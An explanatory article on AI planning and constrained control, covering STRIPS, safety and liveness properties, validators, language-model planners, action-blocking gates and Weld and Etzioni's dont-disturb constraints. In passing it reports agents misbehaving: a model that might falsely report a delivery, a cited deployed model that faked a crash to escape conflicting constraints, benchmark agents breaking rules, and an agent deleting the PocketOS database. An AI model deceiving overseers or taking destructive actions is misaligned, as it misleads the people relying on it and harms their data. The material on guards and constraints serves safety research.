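# Bounded action spaces, goals and procedures in AI planning and constrained control

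## Actions, goals, procedures and instructions

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance to bring about a stated result. Neighbouring fields build controllers that fly aircraft, programs that learn by trial and error and, more recently, software agents in which a large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text) chooses which commands to run. The builder of any such system has to limit it by restricting its actions, fixing its goal, prescribing a procedure or writing instructions in ordinary language. STRIPS, a planner from 1971, used a fixed list of actions, each with conditions for its use. Many agents in 2026 work largely from written instructions. A rule such as "Never enter room B" looks much the same in either system, but the two differ greatly in what can be proved about it.

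### States, actions, plans and policies

A four-room example shows how actions, goals, procedures and instructions differ. A robot in room A holds a parcel that must go to room C. Doors join A to B, B to C, A to D and D to C, so the robot can reach C through either B or D. Someone is asleep in B.

A state is a complete description, within a model, of the situation at one moment. Here it records only which room the robot is in and whether D is locked, so there are eight states. One of them, with the robot inside a locked D, never occurs because the robot locks nothing. The model does not include the sleeper.

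An action takes the robot from one state to another, and its precondition is what must be true before the robot may take it. Moving from A to D requires that the robot be in A and that D be unlocked. Afterwards, the robot and the parcel are in D. There is one move in each direction through each door, and the resulting eight moves make up the action space, the set of actions the robot is able to take. When the robot is in A, two of the eight are available if D is unlocked, and one if it is locked.

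Ghallab, Nau and Traverso (2024), in *Acting, Planning, and Learning*, write γ(*s*, *a*) for the state that follows when the robot takes action *a* in state *s*, and leave γ undefined where the action is unavailable. A planning problem consists of the states, the actions, γ, an initial state and a set of goal states. A plan is a finite sequence of actions. It solves the problem if each action is available when its turn comes and applying them in order ends in a goal state. The shortest solutions here have two moves, either A to B to C or A to D to C.

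All this assumes that every action has one certain outcome. Suppose instead that the door to D sticks one time in ten and leaves the robot in A. The two-move plan now fails in a tenth of runs, because the robot is still in A when it tries the second move. The robot needs a policy, a rule that picks an action based on the current state. In A, the robot tries the door to D, and in D, it goes on to C. With this policy, the trip takes about 2.1 moves on average. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such problems with states, actions, a probability for each possible next state and usually a reward or cost for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action. If the past matters, the modeller has to include the relevant part of it in the state. Some policies give a probability for each action instead of a single choice.

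### One task written four ways

A goal is a condition on the final state, such as the parcel being in C, and does not specify the route. Both two-move plans satisfy it, so a planner with no other basis for choosing may return either, and its choice can depend on the order in which the doors are listed in the input.

A procedure describes the steps: from A to D, then from D to C. Van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff (2008), in *Goals in Agent Systems*, call objectives of this kind "goals-to-do" and those that describe a desired situation "goals-to-be". They point out that a goal-to-do need not be a complete plan and may require only that one action follow another.

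A constraint is a condition on the actions taken or the states passed through, whatever the goal. Linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states, uses ◇ for "at some point" and □ for "at every point". In this notation, the task is ◇(parcel in C) ∧ □¬(robot in B), which means that the parcel gets to C at some point and the robot is outside B at every point.

The fourth version is the sentence "Please take the parcel to C, but don't go through B, someone's asleep in there." Unlike the formal versions, it includes a reason for avoiding B.

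Now somebody locks D.

| How the task is written | D open | D locked |
|---|---|---|
| Goal: parcel in C | Either route | Through B |
| Procedure: A, D, C | Through D | Halts in A |
| Goal, never entering B | Through D | No plan exists |
| English instruction | Through D, most likely | Nobody can derive it |

The procedure fails in an orderly way. The simplest routine that Ghallab and colleagues give for running a plan checks before each step whether the next action is available, and returns "failure" if it is not. What happens next depends on what else the designer built in. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues argue for storing goals explicitly, because a plan may fail in unforeseen circumstances and a stored goal lets the agent make a new plan. In the four rooms this sensible repair does harm, because the new plan for "parcel in C" runs through B. The old procedure kept the robot away from the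 sleeper without mentioning B, so the robot loses that protection when it abandons the procedure.

With the constraint written down, the only move left from A is forbidden, so the planner correctly reports that no plan exists. The parcel stays where it is until a person finds a key, wakes the sleeper or decides to wait.

A language model given the English sentence might also wait. It might ask for the key, or put the parcel down and report the problem. It might creep through B, reasoning that only the sleeper matters and not the room, or it might report a delivery that never took place. Some of these are what a considerate person would do, but none of them follows from the definitions, because the sentence doesn't change the action space, the preconditions or the set of goal states. The move from A to B is as available as it was before. The sentence is one input to a trained function, whose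 output also depends on the training and the rest of the input. Trials can measure how often a given model goes through B, but the results may not carry over to the next version or to a longer conversation.

In existing tests, models often break constraints or skip required steps, though none of these tests uses a setting as simple as the four rooms. In *CCTU* (2026), a test of tool use under stated constraints, every model broke constraints in more than half of the instances, and DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 86.83% of them. Violations were much more common for limits on resources, such as the number of tool calls, and for requirements on the final answer, so the totals are weak evidence about how models handle a single plain prohibition. *MANTRA* (2026) sorted 10,895 failed compliance checks and attributed 76% of them to agents skipping a call that the rules required. Agents rarely made the right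 calls in the wrong order. In three of its domains, the forbidden action that agents took most often was handing the case to a human too early, which suggests that a model facing the locked door might well ask for help, perhaps before trying to open it. Prohibitions such as "stay out of B", which are constraints of omission, may also weaken in long contexts, according to *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026).

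With D locked, "deliver the parcel" and "stay out of B" cannot both be met. *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?* (2026) calls such constraints irreconcilable and reports that a deployed model, under pressure from a user, faked a crash to get out of such a conflict.

### Safety and liveness

The two parts of the constrained task are different kinds of requirement. In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished safety properties, which state that "something will not happen", from liveness properties, which state that "something must happen". Lamport later described this as the distinction between what a program is allowed to do and what it must eventually do.

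*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the exact definitions of safety and liveness. A behaviour is an infinite sequence of states (a run that stops repeats its last state for ever), and a property is a set of such sequences. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it begins with a finite stretch that cannot be continued into a sequence that satisfies it. It is a liveness property if every finite sequence of states can be continued into one that satisfies it.

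"The robot never enters B" is a safety property because any violation happens at a specific moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. "The parcel eventually reaches C" is a liveness property because a robot that has stayed in A for a year may still deliver the parcel. Adding a deadline, as in "The parcel reaches C within ten moves", turns this into a safety property, since after ten moves without a delivery no later move can satisfy it. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so the distinction applies to any requirement on sequences of states.

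A robot that never leaves A satisfies the safety property perfectly, so a proof of safety alone doesn't show that the robot is useful. Proving liveness also tends to require extra assumptions. The sticking door could stick on every attempt. That behaviour has probability zero but is still possible, so "the parcel eventually reaches C" holds with probability one but not in every case, whereas "never in B" holds in every case. Lamport found the same difference in programs made of several processes. To prove liveness, he had to rule out executions in which one process runs for ever and the others never get a turn, but he didn't need to rule them out to prove safety.

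The word "safe" has another meaning in planning. Ghallab and colleagues call a policy safe if it reaches the goal with probability one, even if the robot passes through B every time.

### What a guarantee says

A guarantee is a claim that a property holds for every behaviour the model allows. In Alpern and Schneider's terms, a property is a set of sequences, and a program satisfies it if every sequence the program can produce is in that set.

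In the four-room example, we can prove that the robot never enters B if we remove the two moves that lead there, from A and from C. The robot starts outside B, and none of the six remaining moves ends in B, so by induction it always stays outside. To prove safety, one generally checks that the initial state is permitted and that no step leads out of the permitted states.

The result holds however the robot picks its moves, whether by a search algorithm, a trained network or random choice. It holds even if someone has trained the network badly or manipulated it into aiming for B. An instruction gives no such guarantee, because it works only through the choices of the model that reads it. Shields, which researchers attach to learning systems, extend the idea by also blocking moves that could later lead to a forbidden state.

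A valid proof can still fail to protect anyone, and there are three places where it can come apart.

Ghallab and colleagues write that a perfect model would guarantee that a plan produces its intended final state, but that such a model is very unlikely. Classical planning assumes that nothing changes unless the robot acts, that each action has one certain outcome, that the robot always knows the current state, and that the time actions take can be ignored. If a colleague picks the robot up and sets it down in B, the first assumption fails, and the robot is in B even though the proof based on the model contains no error.

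A specification can also fail to capture its purpose. The rule "never enter B" is meant to keep a robot from waking the person in B, but a robot that beeps in the doorway obeys the rule and still wakes them. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) illustrates this gap in software. The researchers compiled a benchmark's written rules into a gate, a check that can stop an agent's tool call before it runs. The gate eliminated every violation that was recognisable from the recorded state of the task, but it could not catch a wrong argument in a permitted call or a permitted call made for the wrong purpose. For one small model, Qwen3.5-9B, 23 of 100 runs without the gate contained wrongful changes to the data. When the researchers replayed those runs through the rules, the rules fired in 3.

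The same difficulty arises when English is translated into logic. Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, turned people's "don'ts" into temporal-logic constraints that removed unsafe actions from a robot's choices. They reported strict adherence to these constraints in a simulated home and on a real robot, but no proof about the robot's actions can show whether the constraints capture what the person meant.

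The implementation can also violate the property, even when every planned move is permitted. A planner treats "open door" as a single action, but Ghallab and colleagues break it down for an actual robot into identifying the type of door, moving close to the knob, grasping it, turning it, pulling while monitoring the result, and letting go. A move from A to D leaves out as much detail. The robot's turning circle may take it across B's threshold, or someone may have swapped the labels of B and D in the map file.

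### Four grades of restriction

"The robot may not enter B" can describe four quite different arrangements.

The move into B can be absent from the robot's available actions, either because the designer left it off the list or because a precondition rules it out in the current state. The robot then cannot select that move, whatever it computes, and the proof above applies as long as the list matches the actions the machine can perform.

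The move can be blocked, which means the robot can still attempt it but a separate component stops it. If the component checks every attempt and classifies each one correctly, the robot can follow the same sequences of rooms as if the move were absent. But both conditions need their own proof, and the block fails if commands can reach the motors by a second path that bypasses the component.

Entering B can carry a penalty. If each move costs 1 and entering B adds 10, the route through D costs 2 and the route through B costs 12, so a planner that minimizes cost goes through D and does not disturb the sleeper. If D is locked, the lowest-cost plan goes through B. If the robot may also decline the job, it goes through B when the delivery is worth 20 but stays in A when it is worth 5. Whoever sets the reward for delivery therefore decides, perhaps without noticing, whether the robot will enter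 B.

A designer can also merely advise a trained model against an action in a written instruction. The model can still take the action, with no fixed penalty, and the designer has to test the model to find out how often it does.

Labels do not always show which arrangement is in force. *AgentLTL* (2026), a system for checking and enforcing rules on agents' tool calls, compares agents under the same constraints in three settings. In one, the agent runs unhindered and the system scores it afterwards. In another, "soft-block", the system stops violating calls and ends the run after repeated violations of the same constraint. The intermediate setting, "block-and-warn", stops a violating call and issues a warning, but lets the call through if the agent repeats it with the same arguments.

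## The STRIPS planner, 1971: a fixed list of actions and a goal

STRIPS, the Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver, was part of the institute's work on Shakey, a mobile robot that drove between rooms and pushed boxes. Fikes and Nilsson (1971) tested it on a model of a corridor with four rooms. The robot started in one room, which also held three boxes and a light switch too high for it to reach. STRIPS found a plan for each of three tasks.

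| Task | Total computing time | Time spent proving theorems | Actions in the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn on the light switch | 113.1 s | 83.0 s | 6 |
| Push three boxes together | 66.0 s | 49.6 s | 4 |
| Go to a location in another room | 123.0 s | 104.9 s | 5 |

Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the times because most of the program ran as slow interpreted code. The search itself wasted very little, since in all three tasks every action that STRIPS tried in its model ended up in the final plan. To reach the light switch, the robot was to push a box under it and climb onto the box. This plan was correct in the model, but the actual robot could not carry it out because, according to a footnote, it could neither climb boxes nor turn on light switches.

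### Conditions and operators

STRIPS stores a state as a set of statements in predicate logic, such as AT(BOX1, b) for "box 1 is at location b". A common simplification treats a state *s* as the set of conditions that are true, with every other condition false. An operator *o* is the formal description of an action. Besides its preconditions, pre(*o*), it has two lists. The delete list, del(*o*), contains the conditions that stop being true, and the add list, add(*o*), contains those that become true. The operator is available in *s* if pre(*o*) ⊆ *s*, and the next state is then

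γ(*s*, *o*) = (*s* \ del(*o*)) ∪ add(*o*).

The rest of the problem consists of an initial state and a goal *G*. The goal is a set of conditions, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state.

Under this formula, anything not on the delete list stays as it was. The designer doesn't have to write down that pushing one box leaves the walls and the other boxes where they are. Having to state everything an action leaves unchanged is known as the frame problem, and Fikes and Nilsson blamed it for the failure of Green's earlier system on all but trivial problems. That system relied entirely on theorem proving. STRIPS uses a theorem prover only within a single state, to check whether a precondition or the goal follows from the statements there, and uses a separate search to move from state to state.

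### Gathering three boxes

A small example from Fikes and Nilsson needs only two operators. Here *k* stands for a box, and *m* and *n* for places.

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
|---|---|---|---|
| goto(*m*, *n*) | robot at *m* | robot at *m* | robot at *n* |
| push(*k*, *m*, *n*) | robot at *m*, *k* at *m* | robot at *m*, *k* at *m* | robot at *n*, *k* at *n* |

The robot starts at a, and the three boxes are at b, c and d. The goal is for all three boxes to be together at some place *x*.

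STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the initial state. When this fails, it keeps the unfinished proof as a record of what is missing, then looks for an operator whose add list would let the proof continue. One candidate is push(BOX2, *m*, b), which would bring box 2 to where box 1 already is. Its preconditions, that the robot and box 2 are both at *m*, become a subgoal. They don't hold yet, because the robot is at a and the box is at c. The operator goto(*m*, c) would move the robot to c, and its precondition holds with *m* = a. STRIPS therefore applies goto(a, c), then the push, and returns to the original goal from the new state. This strategy of working on the difference between the present state and the goal is called means-ends analysis, and it came from an earlier program, GPS.

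| Action | Robot | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | a | b | c | d |
| goto(a, c) | c | b | c | d |
| push(BOX2, c, b) | b | b | b | d |
| goto(b, d) | d | b | b | d |
| push(BOX3, d, b) | b | b | b | b |

After the fourth action the goal holds with *x* = b.

### What a valid plan guarantees

A plan is valid if it solves the problem as modeled. If the model is right, executing a valid plan achieves the goal.

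Nobody has to trust the planner to confirm that a plan is valid. Planning researchers now usually write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits a problem into two files. As Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain, the domain file defines the types of objects, their possible relationships and the actions, while the task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. In PDDL, the push operator looks like this:

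```
(:action push
  :parameters (?k ?m ?n)
  :precondition (and (robot-at ?m) (at ?k ?m))
  :effect (and (not (robot-at ?m)) (not (at ?k ?m))
               (robot-at ?n) (at ?k ?n)))
```

The effects that begin with "not" form the delete list. A validator, such as the widely used program VAL, reads both files and the plan. Starting from the initial state, it looks up each action in the domain file, checks its preconditions and applies its add and delete lists. In effect, it fills in the table above row by row. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. Given the plan goto(a, c), push(BOX3, d, b), it stops at the second action because the push requires the robot to be at d, but the robot is at c.

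The validator checks plans against the domain file, so an error in that file can make it accept a plan that would fail. Suppose the designer forgets to put "*k* at *m*" on the delete list of push. After one push, the model has box 2 at both c and b, and if the goal is to have it in both places, the validator accepts the plan. Language models that translate English into PDDL can introduce the same kind of error. The validator also cannot check the "action routine", Fikes and Nilsson's name for the program that carries out an operator on the actual robot.

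### How hard it is to find a plan

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that deciding whether a plan exists is PSPACE-complete. This means it is among the hardest problems in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially with the size of the input, however long that takes. No known method solves PSPACE-complete problems in polynomial time.

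Planning is difficult partly because *n* conditions allow up to 2ⁿ states, and a plan may have to pass through nearly all of them. For example, twenty operators are enough to describe a twenty-digit binary counter, but the shortest plan that takes it from all zeros to all ones has 1,048,575 steps. A validator can check that plan in one pass, but it has to go through every step.

Bylander's theorem concerns the worst case, and planners solve many large problems quickly by estimating the distance to the goal. But no fixed time limit is enough for every problem. Corrêa and colleagues ran three leading planners for up to 30 minutes per task on 360 tasks, the largest with hundreds of objects and plans of over a thousand steps. The best, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. When a planner runs out of time, its user doesn't learn whether a plan exists. In the four rooms with D locked, the planner could correctly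 report that no plan existed because it had only a handful of states to search.

### What a goal leaves open

The robot can gather the boxes at b, c or d with four actions. If c is in front of an emergency exit, nothing makes STRIPS avoid it, because neither the model nor the goal includes a condition about blocked exits. In the plan for turning on the light, the robot climbs onto box 1 and off again before pushing it to the switch. Fikes and Nilsson called this plan an "interesting but non-optimal" solution. It also leaves the robot standing on the box, but it achieves the goal, which is only that the light is on.

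Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, argued that goals alone are not enough for choosing actions. A goal sorts outcomes into those that satisfy it and those that don't, so it gives no basis for choosing between two plans that both succeed, and no guidance when no plan can succeed. Their example is a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. The outcomes that satisfy the goal differ in how long the monkey took, how many bananas it got and whether it slipped on a peel. Many of them are worse for the monkey than many outcomes without bananas, but someone judging the monkey's behaviour by the goal alone would find nothing irrational in it.

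Their repair defines goals through preferences. Describe each outcome by whether a proposition γ holds and by everything else that matters, written β. Then γ is a goal if

(γ, β) ≿ (¬γ, β)

for every β that can occur both with and without γ, where ≿ means "is at least as good as". In words, having γ is never worse than not having it, all else being equal. This avoids the absurd claim that every outcome with bananas beats every outcome without them.

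But goals defined this way leave many pairs of outcomes unranked. One outcome ranks at least as high as another only if it satisfies every goal the other satisfies and matches it in all remaining respects. Gathering the boxes at b and gathering them at c satisfy the same goal but differ in where the boxes end up, so the goal does not rank them. Wellman and Doyle wrote that a unique choice also requires information about how strongly the agent prefers one goal over another and how preferences for combinations interact.

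They also found that whether something counts as a goal can depend on how the outcomes are described. Someone who likes wearing a raincoat in the rain but not indoors has no general goal of wearing one, yet wearing one is a goal if the description only allows comparisons between outcomes in which it is raining. Another finding was that part of a compound goal need not be a goal itself. A camper may want a tent with its poles but have no use for the poles alone. This matters for planners that pursue each part of a goal separately, because a part may have undesirable side effects.

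Goals narrow the search and are easy to test, and Wellman and Doyle did not propose abandoning them. Designers have since supplemented goals with action costs, constraints that take priority over the goal and, in planners such as SHOP2, procedures for breaking a task into steps.

### Language models as planners

Several studies up to 2025 concluded that language models could not plan reliably. Corrêa and colleagues found that this was no longer true of the strongest models. They first posted their comparison in November 2025 and later added Gemini 3.1 Pro. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes, and had one attempt without tools. VAL checked every plan. In a second round, the researchers replaced all names in the files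 with random strings, which makes no difference to a classical planner.

| System | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical planner) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
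| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |

Results varied widely between domains. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks about collecting spanners and tightening nuts, while the best planner solved 38. On tasks that coordinate planetary rovers, it solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. Gemini's reasoning traces show that it often recognised four of the eight domains despite the random names, so memory of similar puzzles may have helped there. But its total fell by only seven tasks in the four domains it never recognised. The language models also need far more computing resources than classical planners. DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory, while the planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB and typically solved tasks within seconds.

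A plan that passes VAL has the same guarantee whether it came from Gemini or from LAMA. A language model's plan has no guarantee without this check, and a language model's failure to find a plan does not prove that no plan exists. Smaller models seem particularly weak at judging what can and cannot be reached. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 1,040 questions about planning problems to open models of up to 27 billion parameters, then fitted a statistical model to the pattern of right and wrong answers. Two separate abilities explained the pattern best. With larger size and longer reasoning, models got better at telling which actions are available and what they change, but hardly improved at telling which states are reachable. These models are much smaller than the ones that rival classical planners, so frontier models may not have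 this weakness.

Better planning doesn't fill the gaps that Wellman and Doyle found in goals. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on household and similar tasks in PDDL. In one task, a robot has to put down a knife while a child is nearby. It achieves the goal whether it leaves the knife on the table or shuts it in a drawer. The models received the domain, the goal and the context, but only the validator's version of each task included the conditions under which an action counts as dangerous.

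Gemini 3 Pro failed to produce a working plan in only 0.4% of tasks, but its plans were dangerous in more than 28%. Among GPT-5's working plans, 81.4% were safe, compared with 48.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Across 18 open models, the share of tasks with a working plan rose steeply with model size, from 0.4% to 99.3%. The share in which the model avoided the danger, whether or not its plan worked, stayed between 38% and 57%. A classical planner given only the first version of the task could not detect the danger. If it were given the second version and a goal that requires the danger count to be zero, every valid plan it returned would be safe within the formal model. Unlike a classical planner, a language model can infer some dangers that nobody has written down, but even the best models often missed them in these tests.

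### Preconditions as a check on language models

Preconditions can also be used to check a language model's plan for a robot. *SAGE* (Bui, Moon and colleagues, 2026) uses about 250 lines of Python to track what a household robot has reached, found, picked up and opened. Before each step, the program checks STRIPS-style rules. The robot may pick something up only if it has found an object and its hand is empty, and it may put something into a container only if the container is open. If a step breaks a rule, the program returns the reason and the language model rewrites that part of the plan.

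Across four models and 38 tasks in a simulated home, the gate blocked 206 actions whose preconditions did not hold. It raised the share of steps that the simulator accepted most for a planner that writes the whole plan in one go, with nothing else checking it. That gain was 0.107 and is very unlikely to be due to chance. The share rose by 0.081 for a planner that reasons step by step first, by 0.041 for one that divides the task into subgoals, and by 0.016 for SAGE's own planner, which already checks preconditions while planning. These three gains were not statistically significant.

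Most people would call the blocked actions impossible or premature, though Bui and colleagues describe them as unsafe. For example, a robot that reaches for a potato in a closed fridge fails to get it. The gate's rules would let the robot leave a knife within a child's reach, because no precondition forbids that. On another benchmark, the gate made small models' plans easier to execute but did not make any model better at achieving the task.

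In SAGE, people wrote the rules for the deployed gate. In *MetaAct* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes them from records of failed and successful runs. The model chooses from six types of rule, such as "one action must happen before another", and fills in the parameters rather than writing code. A fixed compiler turns the result into a guard that blocks actions. The system then replays old runs to see what the guard would have blocked. It accepts the guard if it catches something in at least 30% of the failed runs, blocks few of the actions that had an effect, and blocks few of the actions in successful runs. In an early trial that used only failures, the proposed guard wrongly interfered with 61.4% of successful runs.

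Zhao and colleagues then compared the same lessons in two forms, as text in the model's instructions and as compiled guards. In ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments, an agent may have to select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the run at once. Agents broke the target rules in 70% of runs both with no added rule and with the rule in their instructions, but in 0% with the guard. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, they broke them in 40% of runs with no added rule, 39% with instructions and 1% with the guard. Average task scores rose by 10.1 points out of 100 in ScienceWorld and 8.0 in WebShop.

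The researchers counted violations with the same guard that did the blocking, so a figure near zero is unsurprising. In a further experiment on ScienceWorld, the full system had a violation rate of 16.7%, averaged over three repetitions, so the near-zero rate does not hold across all their tests. More informatively, a correct written rule made almost no difference to what these agents did, although stronger models might follow it more often.

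A guard can also be wrong. On runs that weren't used to decide which guards to accept, the accepted guards had a harmful blocking rate of 6.5%, compared with 23.1% for the rejected ones. Zhao and colleagues claim only a local guarantee that an action the current guard rejects cannot get through. The agent can still fail in ways that none of the six rule types can express.

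## A software assistant that must not destroy files, 1994: constraints that outrank the goal

A STRIPS planner counts any plan that reaches the goal as a success, whatever else the plan changes. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) illustrates the danger with a "softbot", or software robot, that is told to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds, but it deletes irreplaceable LaTeX files (the source text of documents) without first copying them to tape. In a similar accident in 2026, an AI agent whose limits existed only as instructions deleted the PocketOS database.

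"The First Law of Robotics," a 1994 paper by Weld and Etzioni, takes its title from Isaac Asimov's law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. That law takes priority over obeying orders, and Weld and Etzioni wanted a version of that priority that a planner could enforce. They considered giving the agent a utility function, which ranks outcomes by how desirable they are, but the agent would then have to search for the best plan instead of any acceptable one, and in the worst case examine every plan. They also considered having the agent prove in a general temporal logic that each action is harmless, but judged this intractable. They settled on two kinds of constraint, dont-disturb and restore, which can express less than a utility function but fit more easily into existing planning algorithms.

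### New violations only

This constraint protects files that have no backup:

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(*f*) ∨ isa(*f*, file))

Here *f* stands for any file name, and the condition is that *f* is on tape or is still a file on the disk. In the general definition, *C* is the condition, W₀ describes the world at the start, and Wⱼ describes it after the *j*-th action of the plan. The plan satisfies dont-disturb(*C*) if, after every action and for every substitution θ of particular objects for the variables,

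if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wⱼ ⊨ *C*θ,

where ⊨ means "entails". Whatever satisfied the condition at the start must go on satisfying it throughout the plan.

If the condition was false for some object at the start, the constraint does not apply to that object. Weld and Etzioni give the example of a rule that all of Gore's files be protected from reading. If Gore's .plan file is already readable when the agent receives its orders, the agent need not protect it, but it must not make any of Gore's other files readable. The exemption lasts for the whole plan. A scratch file that the agent creates was neither on disk nor on tape at the start, so the agent may delete it without a backup.

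Because of this exemption, a user can combine any number of dont-disturb constraints without checking whether they conflict. Each one preserves only what is true at the start, so an agent that changes nothing satisfies them all. With ordinary constraints, which require a condition to hold over some period, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a set is consistent. Weld and Etzioni even allow dont-disturb(*P*(*x*) ∧ ¬*P*(*x*)). No state could satisfy that condition, but they read the constraint as forbidding changes to any instance of *P*, which amounts to applying the definition to *P*(*x*) and ¬*P*(*x*) separately.

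The constraints can still conflict with the goal, since an agent that changes nothing leaves the disk full.

### Safety, then the goal, then tidiness

When a dont-disturb constraint conflicts with the goal, the constraint takes precedence. If the softbot can free enough space only by deleting valuable files, it should refuse the request. Unlike a penalty, the constraint holds however much the user values free space.

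For many side effects, such a strict rule would be a nuisance. An agent that searches old mail may have to uncompress the files first, and the user only minds if they stay that way. The constraint restore(compressed(*f*)) covers this case. It applies only to the final state Wₙ, and it gives way to the goal *G*:

if W₀ ⊨ *C*θ, then Wₙ ⊨ *C*θ or *G* ⊨ ¬*C*θ.

A user who asks for an uncompressed file overrides the constraint for that file. Weld and Etzioni also wanted the user's order to prevail when it doesn't mention compression but every way of carrying it out leaves a file uncompressed. The formula does not cover that case, because the goal does not logically imply the mess. Their planning procedure handles it by first finding a safe plan for the goal, then adding a cleanup goal for each mess the plan makes and abandoning any cleanup goal it cannot achieve.

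This procedure can leave an avoidable mess. If two actions would each achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess can't be cleaned up, it does not go back and try the other. Weld and Etzioni never saw this happen in the cases they investigated. They thought this was partly because most actions in software and kitchens are reversible.

### Four responses to a dangerous action

Before the planner adds an action, it checks each of the action's effects against each dont-disturb constraint to work out when the effect would violate it. After the command `rm paper.tex`, paper.tex is no longer a file, which makes one half of the tape constraint false. The command therefore violates the constraint exactly when the other half is also false, meaning paper.tex is not on tape.

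If a violation is possible, the planner has four responses.

| Response | When it is possible | For `rm paper.tex` |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | The effect was already true at the start | No, because paper.tex exists |
| Confront | The effect depends on a condition that the planner can make false first | No, because the deletion is unconditional |
| Evade | The planner can make the rest of the constraint true | Yes, by copying paper.tex to tape first |
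| Refuse | Always | Yes, by looking for another way to free space |

Confrontation would help with a copy command, which destroys an old file only if one with the target name already exists. The planner can add the subgoal that the name be free. When the planner refuses an action, it still pursues the user's goal. It leaves out only that action and searches for another way to achieve the subgoal the action was meant to achieve.

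Weld and Etzioni's wording of disavowal is slightly too permissive. Suppose old.tex exists only on tape at the start. The agent copies it to disk and erases the tape, which the constraint permits because the file is now on disk. Then it deletes the file. The planner disavows the effect of this deletion, that old.tex is not on disk, because it was also true at the start. But old.tex is now gone from both places, which violates the definition. To prevent this, the planner would have to test whether the constraint itself was already false for old.tex at the start.

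The comparison is fast, taking time proportional to *e* × *c*, where *e* is the number of separate facts in the action's effects and *c* is the number of basic statements in the constraint after it is rewritten in a standard form. For `rm paper.tex` and the tape constraint, *e* is 1 and *c* is 2. Disavowal adds time proportional to the size of the initial state, and refusal takes constant time.

The total search time is harder to predict. Refusing actions leaves fewer options to explore, which sometimes speeds up the planner, but it can also force the planner to search much deeper for a safe plan, or to search forever. Sometimes no safe plan exists. The planner can also miss a safe plan that does exist, because it may consider an action before it has settled which object the action applies to. The test may then demand more than the constraint requires. Weld and Etzioni believed that preventing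 these misses would make the test take exponential time in the worst case.

### What the softbot has to know

The guarantee depends on the usual assumptions of classical planning: complete information, no outside changes and predictable actions. The designer must also list every change each action makes.

If the softbot's records show that paper.tex is on tape but the tape is unreadable, the softbot deletes the only readable copy, even though every step of its plan passes the test. The file's safety depends just as much on which facts the model includes. Suppose the softbot also has a command that empties a file but keeps its name. After the command runs, paper.tex is still a file, so the constraint holds even though the text is gone.

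The definition also causes a problem when other people use the system, because it compares later states with the initial one regardless of who caused the difference. If a colleague deletes an unsaved draft while the softbot is working, the condition becomes false and the softbot's plan violates the constraint, even though the softbot did nothing to the file. For a system with several agents, the definition would need to account for who caused each change.

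Weld and Etzioni wrote that their work "raises more questions than it answers". They listed these:

- whether dont-disturb and restore are the right way to represent harm;
- how the safety of agents relates to the wider field of software safety;
- whether an agent can weigh one harm against another without expensive decision-theoretic methods;
- what anyone can guarantee about the use of resources;
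- how to drop the assumptions of a static world and complete information, which they considered the most important question.

Achieving some goals legitimately uses up resources. Weld and Etzioni proposed a min-consume constraint, which would require the agent to use as little as possible of a valuable resource. However, to find the plan that uses the least, the agent may have to examine every plan, which they had avoided by rejecting utility functions.

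Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni call an agent "vigilant" if it prevents people from harming themselves, and they see a primitive form of this in programs that ask users to confirm before deleting all files. They suggested giving each constraint an extra argument that names whose actions it covers, such as the agent itself, a person named Sam, or everyone. But the agent doesn't know what Sam is trying to do, so it might undo his work or tidy up before he has finished. They expected users to find vigilance extremely annoying. An agent with incomplete information might also spend all its time checking whether anyone is in danger instead of doing useful work.

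### Constraints on the whole plan in PDDL3

PDDL gained similar constraints for the fifth International Planning Competition. *Plan Constraints and Preferences in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2005) defined operators that apply to the whole sequence of states S₀, …, Sₙ that a plan passes through. Three are especially useful for safety.

| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| always φ | φ is true in every state, including the first |
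| at-most-once φ | φ is true during at most one unbroken stretch |
| sometime-before φ ψ | if φ is true in some state, ψ is true in an earlier one |

Under an at-most-once constraint, a truck can wait in a city for five steps because that counts as one visit, but it breaks the constraint if it leaves and returns. Gerevini and Long distinguish such constraints from physical limits, which belong in the actions' preconditions. They give legal requirements and operating procedures as examples of constraints that every valid plan must respect.

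The backup rule can take this form:

```
(:constraints
  (sometime-before (deleted paper) (on-tape paper)))
```

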